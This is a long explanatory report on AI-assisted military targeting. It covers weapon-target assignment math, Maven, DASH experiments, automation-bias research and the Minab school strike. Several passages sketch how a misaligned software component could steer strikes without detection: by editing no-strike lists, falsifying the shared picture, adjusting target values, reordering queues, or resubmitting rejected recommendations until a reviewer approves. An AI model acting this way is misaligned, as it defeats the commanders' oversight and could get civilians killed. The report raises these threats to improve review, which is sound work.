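A second sensor has a good chance of finding the launcher, because the launcher's radar may give off a signal that no cargo truck would. But the sensor has to be covering the farm at the right time, and the two sources need to be reasonably independent. ISS Tracker reports that NGA is developing models that combine several types of data, including optical and radar images. These may catch errors that a model using only one type would miss. But if one model interprets both the video and the radar, a flaw in that model can affect both interpretations.

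Analysts reviewing the detector's output are better at catching false labels than missing ones. An analyst who opens the image of the "cargo truck" may recognize the launcher under the netting, but if the detector draws no box around an object, the analyst has nothing to review. A headquarters could reduce this problem by having analysts inspect a random sample of images in which the detector found nothing.

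No-strike lists protect places such as hospitals. If a detector labels a listed hospital as an ammunition depot, the list can still stop the attack, as long as the hospital's listed location is correct and up to date. The list can't protect the helicopters, because the threat to them is missing from the map. The list also needs protection, since a component that could edit it could remove the hospital.

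NGA has set up an accreditation program to check detectors before people rely on them. By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them used in NGA Maven, Whitworth said. He also stressed that positive identification of a target belongs to the president, the secretary of defense and the people to whom they delegate engagement authority. So a person confirms the target before a strike, but that person may be relying on the same mistaken label as everyone else. The supply flight is not an attack, so it might not go through this human check.

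Before a unit depends on the software, independent testing could show how often such errors occur. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had sharply cut back on testing major weapons systems and assessing the risk of harm to civilians. With less testing, the helicopter crews are more likely to be the first to discover that a detector confuses launchers with trucks.

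## How does the software rank targets and match weapons to them?

When the detector labeled an air-defense launcher as a cargo truck, the missile best suited to destroying the launcher went to a fuel depot. That result came from two calculations, one that ranked the targets by importance and another that paired the available weapons with them.

Staff have traditionally done this work by hand. According to Defense One (2026), intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets, a specialist called a "weaponeer" matches them with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes. Other officers turn the results into a war plan and then into orders for aircrews. The full cycle for a day of planned air missions takes 72 hours. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Lingel, Hagen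 and colleagues (2020) judged this too slow for the digital world. They listed planning meetings and heavy reliance on Microsoft Office among the obstacles to modernizing the cycle. Six years later, it still took 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Researchers call the basic calculation the weapon-target assignment problem. A planner has several weapons and several targets, and wants to leave as little enemy value standing as possible:

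minimize Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- Vᵢ is the value of target i.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon j destroys target i if it attacks.
- xᵢⱼ is the planner's decision: 1 if weapon j goes to target i, and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon can go to only one target.
- Πⱼ means "multiply over all the weapons," which gives the chance that target i survives.
- Σᵢ means "add up over all the targets."

A weapon sent elsewhere has an exponent of 0, which makes its factor 1, so it doesn't affect the target's chance of survival. If two weapons with 0.8 and 0.5 chances of destroying a target both attack it, its chance of survival is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. This assumes that the weapons succeed or fail independently. If both rely on the same wrong coordinates, both will probably miss, and the formula will overstate the benefit of sending two.

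Suppose that target A is an air-defense launcher worth 10 and target B is a fuel depot worth 6. Weapon 1, a missile, has a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.7 chance of destroying the depot. Weapon 2, a smaller rocket, has chances of 0.5 and 0.3. The planner can use both weapons in four ways:

| Missile goes to | Rocket goes to | Expected value destroyed | Expected value surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
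| Launcher | Depot | 8 + 1.8 = 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Depot | Launcher | 4.2 + 5 = 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Launcher | Launcher | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Depot | Depot | 4.74 | 11.26 |

The best plan sends the missile to the launcher and the rocket to the depot. The missile is the better weapon against both targets, so the planner has to compare how much it gains over the rocket at each one. At the launcher, the missile raises the chance of destruction by 0.3, which is worth 3. At the depot, it raises the chance by 0.4, which is worth only 2.4.

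If the depot were worth more than 7.5, the missile's advantage there would exceed 3 and the optimizer would choose the swap. Whoever sets the values can therefore change which target a weapon is assigned to. A person or program could redirect the missile to the depot by raising the depot's value from 6 to 8, or by lowering the launcher's from 10 to just under 8, without sending an order or changing the optimizer. An inspector who rechecked the arithmetic would find no error.

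The software would also recommend the swap if someone entered the missile's chance of destroying the launcher as 0.73 instead of 0.8. Tests on a firing range can expose that error, but they can't show that a launcher is worth 10, because that value depends on what a commander wants to achieve.

AI may already influence these priorities. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reports that Claude helped to prioritize potential targets in MSS. It doesn't explain whether the model assigned scores, sorted a list or only summarized the intelligence for a person who ranked the targets. A detector's label can also set the value, as it did for the mislabeled launcher.

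### Why large cases are hard

With two weapons and two targets, the planner can check every assignment on paper. Ten of each give 10 billion possible assignments if every weapon must be used, and twenty of each give about 10²⁶. Good software can rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

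The multiplication in the formula makes the problem difficult. The benefit of sending a rocket to the launcher depends on whether a missile is already on its way there, so the software can't score each pairing separately and add up the scores.

Planning software can save time with a shortcut, such as choosing the single best pairing first and then the best of what remains. This works in the original example. But if the depot is worth 8, the shortcut still sends the missile to the launcher, because that pairing has the highest individual score. The rocket then goes to the depot, for a total of 10.4, while swapping the two weapons would have scored 10.6. The difference in score is small, but the shortcut has changed the missile's target even though everyone agreed on the values.

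### Range, stocks and civilians nearby

Real plans have constraints that the basic formula leaves out. An aircraft may lack the fuel to reach the launcher, or another unit's helicopters may be using the airspace. In such cases, the software rules out the pairing. If the missile cannot reach the launcher, the swap is the best remaining plan in the example.

Weapon stocks are harder to handle because the formula ignores future needs. An unused missile scores nothing, so there is no penalty for firing the last one at a minor target. Planners can correct this by holding some missiles back or subtracting a penalty for each one used, but someone then has to decide how many to hold back or how large the penalty should be.

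Planners can treat danger to civilians in the same two ways. They can forbid any strike that exceeds a set level of risk, or they can subtract a penalty from the strike's score. Suppose the launcher is near houses and only the missile's large warhead endangers them. If the penalty is greater than 0.6, the swap scores higher. With a penalty, the software trades danger to civilians against military value, and whoever sets the penalty chooses the rate. A ban doesn't allow that trade, although someone still has to estimate the risk.

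Much of the information behind these constraints comes from the fused picture. A component that can write to the picture could rule out the missile strike by placing a friendly patrol beside the launcher. An accurate entry would protect the patrol, but the software would also rule out the strike if no patrol were there, leaving an enemy launcher intact.

### Maven's asset tasking recommender

The AI Asset Tasking Recommender in MSS ranks weapons for a strike. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, it accounts for which munition suits the target, what weapons each aircraft carries, how long each aircraft would take to arrive, and where friendly and partner forces are.

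Users compare the candidate aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, but not by what else each aircraft could be doing. An officer who sorts by time to strike will see the nearest suitable aircraft at the top, even if it carries the last missile of a kind needed in an hour for a more important target.

The Pentagon has not published the recommender's formula. In its public demonstrations, the user picks one target and compares the assets that could strike it. If staff work through targets one at a time, the order of the queue matters. In the example above, the missile is the better weapon for both targets, so an officer assigns it to whichever comes first. The plan scores 9.8 if that is the launcher and 9.2 if it is the depot. A component that could only reorder the queue would then determine which target got the missile.

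In early trials, Central Command found that algorithms proposing weapons and overall plans of attack "frequently fell short," according to TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes*. By the war with Iran, US forces were relying on such tools in combat. In Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley describes MSS identifying the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generating plans that included the direction of attack and the munitions. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in that war. The Pentagon has not released figures showing how often the recommendations were sound.

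Estimates of how many targets the software can handle also vary. Sandboxx puts it at up to 1,000 proposed targets an hour. Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven draws on interviews with its staff, told GZERO Media (2026) that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. Her estimate is more credible, and 5,000 a day is still one target every 17 seconds. US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS, so a backlog of target recommendations could build up quickly.

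### The Joint Fires Network

The Joint Fires Network (JFN) addresses the same matching problem across a whole theater of war. The options include land-based missiles, jets, submarines and cyberattacks, which belong to different services. Thomas Browning, the Pentagon official then overseeing the project, described the problem as "who should shoot who," according to Breaking Defense's *‘Who should shoot who?’*.

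Browning said that a theater headquarters probably should not press a "fire" button 5,000 times, but that its units should not all chase the ball like children playing soccer either. The worked example shows why sending every weapon to the same target is wasteful. Sending the missile to the launcher destroys an expected value of 8. Adding the rocket raises this by only 1, whereas the rocket would achieve 1.8 at the depot.

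The project grew out of a 2019 meeting where senior officers concluded that their command methods would be inadequate for a war in 2025. In April 2023, Adm. John Aquilino, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, complained that developers were making him "toys" when he might soon have a war to fight. The command tested version 1.0 in an exercise in June 2024, and the Pentagon planned a second version for 2025. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and JFN together.

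When the software matches targets to weapons across services, the formula doesn't account for who has the authority to fire each weapon. A submarine may be the best choice for a target that an Army headquarters has found, but the Army officer who sees the recommendation can't order the submarine to fire and has to persuade someone who can.

### From a single pairing to a whole plan

A strike usually needs more than one weapon. Capt. Steven Mohan, an Air Force officer who tested matching tools in 2025, described needing a weapon on each of two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. He told DefenseScoop that assembling such a package by hand was "a very slow process" (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025).

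A course of action is a complete plan that sets out who does what, in which order and by which route. Software that generates one has to match weapons to targets and solve several other problems at the same time. If a bomber can approach from the north or the west, for example, each route carries different risks and may need different tankers, jammers and escorts.

Park and colleagues, who work for South Korean defense and research institutions, divide planning into four parts: analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them in wargames or simulations, and choosing one. They describe several ways to automate this work. Rule-based software follows written doctrine, so staff can trace its reasoning. Models trained to turn raw data directly into a plan can handle more information but are hard to explain. More recently, researchers have tried language models, which can draft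 plans quickly. Park and colleagues propose combining these methods, but they have published only a design, not a test of a finished system. They add that military secrecy makes it hard to judge how well existing plan-generating software works.

Such plans also depend on predictions of what the enemy will do. If the software predicts a counterattack from the east but it comes from the north, the plan can fail even if it matches weapons to targets well.

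Generators are harder to inspect than the simple optimizer. An officer can look up the depot's value in the optimizer and ask who changed it from 6 to 8. A language model that drafts a plan may rank the depot above the launcher without recording any values. It can produce reasons when prompted, but other plausible reasons might have supported the launcher.

### How the Air Force compared human and machine plans

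The best public evidence on these tools comes from the US Air Force's experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force ran three in 2025. In each, software developers spent about two weeks building tools beside the officers and enlisted personnel who would use them in a simulated battle.

DASH 1, in April, dealt with the early planning step of working out what actions are possible against a given unit or in response to a given event. US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff made decisions seven times faster with AI and produced three times as many valid solutions. The machines made about as many errors as people did. Because the staff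 always used the AI second, practice may explain part of the improvement.

DASH 2 tested weapon-target pairing in July. Six companies and one military team built tools to find the best available weapon for an identified target, and the Air Force compared crews working with and without them. When an order arrived, the software displayed a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The tools could rank the weapons by the commander's intent, or stated aims, so the wording of those aims could affect which weapon came first.

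The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans during a battle, so in practice the ranking determines which ones a person considers.

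The software was about as accurate as people, but it generated so many more options that it also produced far more bad ones. The Air Force said only about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that share above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a set of 6,000 solutions would contain 1,800 invalid ones.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the program, said the mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The weapon, aircraft and target might all look right on the screen, and only someone who knew the weapon and had checked the weather would spot the error.

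Officials gave very different figures for the software's speed. Claude said it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. Neither official explained the difference. The eight seconds cover only writing the plans, and someone who then spent a minute checking each of the ten would lose much of the advantage.

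In September, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools produced plans in less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It rated 97 percent of the best tools' plans "viable and tactically valid," compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

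The comparison favored the AI tools in several ways. The 97 percent was the best tool's score, and the Air Force published no scores for the others. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the winning company had cleaned up all the data and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use. The human planners had to read and remember about 20 pages. The organizers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

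DASH 3 also did little to settle the concern about weather, because the simulation could not fully include it and people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The best tool's 97 percent is therefore not evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2.

The experiments are still good evidence that software can produce usable options much faster than people, at least with clean data. A real staff may also be tired, short of time and faced with unfamiliar weapons, so the difficult conditions in DASH 3 were not entirely unfair. But Ohlund said that none of its six commercial tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward a plan forces could carry out.

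### Connecting the tools

In May 2026, the Air Force linked several of these steps. One tool identified objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that an air battle manager said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The Air Force was still analyzing the data, so this is one participant's impression. A later DASH experiment used the same approach, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures for it.

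Connecting the tools saves people from copying results between them. It also removes a chance for someone to notice a mistake, such as a launcher labeled as a truck.

Ohlund said that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but can prepare the options for a general who has that authority. The software helps prepare those options, so it can shape operations that its user cannot order.

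The Air Force expects people to do less of this work. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that a human "in the loop" helps to build the decision. With a human "on the loop," the computer makes, sorts, prioritizes and sequences all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. Under this definition, the software waits for a decision. Lingel and colleagues instead use "on the loop" for a process that a person oversees and can interrupt, so the software can continue unless somebody stops it. A headquarters that promised to keep a human "on the loop" could therefore mean either recommend permission or permission to task automatically.

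### The Agent Network

The Pentagon launched the Agent Network in June 2026 to bring AI agents into targeting and battle management. Its AI office is developing the network with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The network builds on Palantir's command software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies technology for coordinating the agents.

According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds." The Pentagon says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promised rigorous testing but released no results with the announcement.

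In the worked example, a planner supplied the launcher and the depot and asked the optimizer for the best assignment. Because these agents scan continuously by themselves, they can also influence which targets come up for discussion and when.

The Pentagon's assurance depends on what "select" means. If an agent finds 40 possible targets and presents three, it has left out 37 before the commander selects one. The assurance could still be accurate, because only the commander chose a target to attack. But a commander who wanted to check that choice would need a way to see the other 37.

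The assurance also covers only selecting and striking targets, not relabeling objects in the fused picture or sending a drone for a closer look. Recommend permission does not allow either of those actions, and the Pentagon has not explained whether the agents may take them.

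## When does a recommendation become the decision?

A commander who picks one of three targets recommended by the Agent Network may not have decided much. If the commander would have approved whatever was listed first, the ranking determined the target, and the approval determined only that there would be an attack. The recommendation was only advice if the commander would have rejected a bad first entry and asked for alternatives.

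A component with recommend permission effectively makes the decision when its reviewers can no longer change the result, or no longer try to. This can happen without anyone changing any permissions.

### Approving without deciding

Suppose an officer on a night shift receives 60 strike recommendations in six hours, or one every six minutes. Each comes with a map, an image, a proposed weapon and a confidence score. In six minutes, the officer can read the entry and compare the location with the no-strike list. Getting a new drone image or finding the analyst who wrote the original report would take much longer.

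More time would not help much if the officer had nothing new to look at. When the image, the label and the description all come from the same record, they can match even if the record is wrong. To catch the mistake, the officer needs information from another source, such as a recent photograph, a nearby patrol or a database that the software did not use.

The software has also sorted the list before the officer sees it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that the way such software presents a recommendation can make people more likely to take its assessment for granted. An officer who reads "launcher, 94 percent" before opening the image will probably look for a launcher. Wood and colleagues also worry that people will use these systems to offload the moral and legal burden of deciding who might die.

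Rejecting a recommendation can take more effort than approving it. Approval takes one click, while a rejection may require a written reason, and the officer may later have to explain to a superior why the launcher wasn't struck. A cautious officer may still prefer to let a target go. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

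Which pressure is stronger probably depends on what the headquarters measures. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, concludes from recent research that time is the most compelling measure of how well AI works in targeting. He also wants doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene. If superiors judged a unit mainly by its speed, the unit would have a reason to keep those points few.

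A component whose aims differ from its users' could also resubmit a rejected recommendation. Suppose officers reject a bad recommendation 90 percent of the time, and the component submits it ten times with slightly different descriptions. If each review is independent, the chance that somebody approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Software that attached earlier rejections to each new submission would make this tactic much harder.

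### What the reviewer never sees

An officer reviewing a list can reject bad entries but cannot restore those the software left off. This problem starts with the software that detects possible targets. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College proposal, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect AI to find up to thousands of possible targets in seconds, far faster than analysts can re-inspect them. They propose a controller that uses the detector's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance to determine which detections may skip re-inspection, though a person would still authorize every strike.

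Under this design, the officer who authorizes the strike may be the first person to look at the target. Lowrance and colleagues are more comfortable skipping the earlier check because the final one remains, but skipping it leaves the final officer with more errors to catch. To prevent a backlog, they suggest allowing several officers to authorize strikes and busy headquarters to pass targets to other headquarters. This would give each officer more time per target, but no more information about it.

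The controller cannot help with missed targets, because an object the detector never flags has no confidence score. Lowrance and colleagues also rely on analysts to spot-check the sensor data for these targets without cues from the AI.

Evidence can go missing in the same way. If an old report would have cleared a building but the software did not attach it to the target file, the officer has no reason to search for it.

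### Experiments on automated advice

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2014 of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included air traffic control and the supervision of uncrewed aircraft. For each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated how closely performance followed that ranking. A score of +1 means performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 means it always got worse.

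More automation helped people perform better when it worked (average score +0.51), but made them perform worse when it broke down and they had to take over by hand (score −0.34). People also tended to lose track of the situation as automation increased, although the results varied between experiments.

Both effects were larger in six experiments where the automation went from analyzing information (stage two) to choosing an action (stage three). The score for normal performance rose to +0.68, and the score after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over.

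The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a wrong recommendation, which may look like a right one. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of studies reasonable but doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex systems. A targeting cell, with its many people and programs, is such a system. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test people at the point where software starts choosing, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate in a headquarters.

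Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automation, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people would follow wrong recommendations, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia.

Each participant had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants answered, usually received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. People with the least AI background leaned slightly toward distrusting the algorithm. Those with a little more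 knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most experienced.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures cover the easier trials, in which participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft.

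The percentages also include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates that the advice changed 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of civilians' answers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so people probably distrusted the AI much less often than that.

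The description of the adviser also affected the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. It is normally sensible to trust a tested system more, but the researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate its accuracy. Whoever writes the confidence label in command software can influence the reviewer in the same way.

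These results may understate the problem in a headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an MSS user sees the yellow box first. They did not have to justify rejecting the advice, and the experiment did not test whether people notice what the software leaves out. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the software is consistently accurate, so better software could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

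Serving officers have more experience than cadets and more at stake than survey participants. Kahn and colleagues say their study provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend repeating the test with mid-career officers.

### The first day of the Iran war

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, US forces using MSS struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the approvals and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target, while forty officers would have had nearly an hour each. The actual number of officers approving targets is not public.

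The officers probably had earlier work to draw on that morning. Staff usually plan deliberate attacks 24 to 96 hours in advance, according to Lowrance and colleagues. At least one site hit in the first few hours, a school in the town of Minab, was reportedly on a target list as a military site, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Staff may therefore have examined many of the targets before the first strike.

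The later pace fits this explanation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 by the one-month mark, so the average after the first day was about 400 a day, or one every three and a half minutes. The later targets may not have received more careful review, because once forces had worked through the prepared list, they probably faced more launchers and vehicles that had just moved, which staff had less time to study.

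Accounts of what the AI did on the first day also differ. The Decoder reported that Claude, working inside MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with MSS and other software to identify points of interest. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said MSS helped identify the top-priority targets. If most of the targets were already on file, the software may have mainly influenced which ones forces struck first and how soon.

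Preparing targets early gives people more time to study them, but the information can go out of date before the attack.

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iran's ambassador to the UN put the number at 175 or more. Most of the dead were children.

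More than 120 days later, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Central Command had received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the delay on failures that went back years and might involve several layers of the system. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

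Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an intelligence error probably caused it. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because it was in a system that was not connected to the others.

CNN's sources said that officials had, for the sake of "expediency," ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the target-development platform itself displayed alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times account, the reviewers lacked a vital piece of information. Both accounts could be true, since an alert that a file is old would not have shown that the building was now a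 school.

A more thorough check could have found the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But unless the reviewers compared new images with old ones, their outdated information gave them little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

AI's role in the strike remains unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the same Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in the unreleased review said that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The headline claims more than the article does. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than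 AI.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision. Maven could have recommended the site because an old database entry described it as military, and a person could then have approved it. Staff working from a paper list with the same entry might have made the same mistake. In that case, the AI would have sped up the process so that the entry led to a strike before anyone checked it.

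Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such software might well have flagged the walls at Minab if it had compared every target with new satellite images, but it would have found no discrepancy if it had only checked one record against another copied from it.

### The September 2026 hearing

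The strike was part of the background to a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot an error and intervene before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time needed for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

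Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether a person exercised any real judgment before a strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, also reports testimony from Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics. He argued that the degree of autonomy matters less than how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. A small change in a statistical system's input can produce a very different output, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why.

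An audit of the software would still cover only part of the decision. Investigators would also need to know what the officer saw, what else the officer opened and how long the review took.

### The dispute over Lavender

The commission also entered into its record a 2024 article about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Wood and colleagues describe how Lavender gives people a risk score based on signs such as phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It then ranks them and marks those with the highest scores for possible attack.

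The article, by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, drew on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. If so, the human review could have caught very few of the errors, because most of the people wrongly marked would also have been men.

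The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and described its software as tools for analysts. Israel has defended Gospel, a companion system that finds buildings and other structures to attack, in a similar way. According to Wood and colleagues, it says that a person must approve any lethal or destructive action and has compared Gospel to a glorified Excel sheet. But even a spreadsheet can strongly influence what forces attack if officers work down it from the top.

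Kahn and colleagues consider reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect." Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This would move the main decision from the reviewer to whoever set the threshold. Lowering the required score adds people to the list without new evidence against them, and a reviewer who spends longer on the same data may not be able to tell who should come off it.

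Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute over review times without records of how long each review took.

### Does the software leave more time for judgment?

Supporters of MSS argue that it improves human judgment by removing clerical work. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." CSIS's best evidence is Scarlet Dragon, the 18th Airborne Corps' exercise series, in which about 20 people matched the 2003 cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. According to the assessment that CSIS quotes, many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history.

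Kahn and colleagues describe the result as a hundredfold reduction in the time needed for accurate targeting, but the assessment describes similar performance with about a hundredth of the staff. The public summary also doesn't report how many wrong recommendations the 20 people received or how many they caught.

The argument about time is still serious. If gathering data really took up 97 percent of analysts' time, as Cukor estimated, software that did all the gathering would give them about 33 times as much time to think. They could handle ten times as many targets and still spend more than three times as long thinking about each.

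The gain disappears if the number of targets rises far enough. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. With fifty times as many targets, the analysts would have a third less time for each than they had before. They would have even less if the headquarters also cut staff.

Cukor's percentages are rough, but the calculation shows that commanders can use the time the software saves for either more careful review or a faster campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the AI had largely worked as programmed in Iran and that the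 people using it may have been unable to keep up.

### How to measure real review

The Pentagon has not published the figures that would show how much difference its officers' approvals make. The simplest is the rejection rate, the share of recommendations that officers turn down. It means little unless the headquarters also knows how many recommendations were wrong. If 10 percent were wrong and officers rejected 2 percent, at least 8 percent of all recommendations were wrong but approved. If only 1 percent were wrong, the same rejection rate could reflect very careful work.

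Older figures for Maven show why both numbers matter. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. An analyst who accepted nearly every label then would have let many errors through. The detectors have probably improved since, so a high acceptance rate today could be reasonable.

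Time per approval is easy to log, but the average can hide very short reviews. An officer who spends two hours on one difficult target and ten seconds on each of nine others averages about 12 minutes. The headquarters would learn more from the shortest review times and from whether the officer opened the original image or any source outside the recommendation.

Planting errors is a more direct test. Airport security already does this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch. A headquarters could add known false targets to the queue and count how many the officers caught, as long as the software removed every planted target before an order could go out.

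The test needs many cases, because even catching all 50 planted errors would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 percent. The errors also need to resemble the ones that matter. Officers who always notice a truck labeled as a launcher might still approve a building whose file is ten years out of date. To test for omissions, the headquarters could leave a known enemy launcher off the ranked list, or remove a report that would have ruled out a target, and see whether anyone looked for the missing information.

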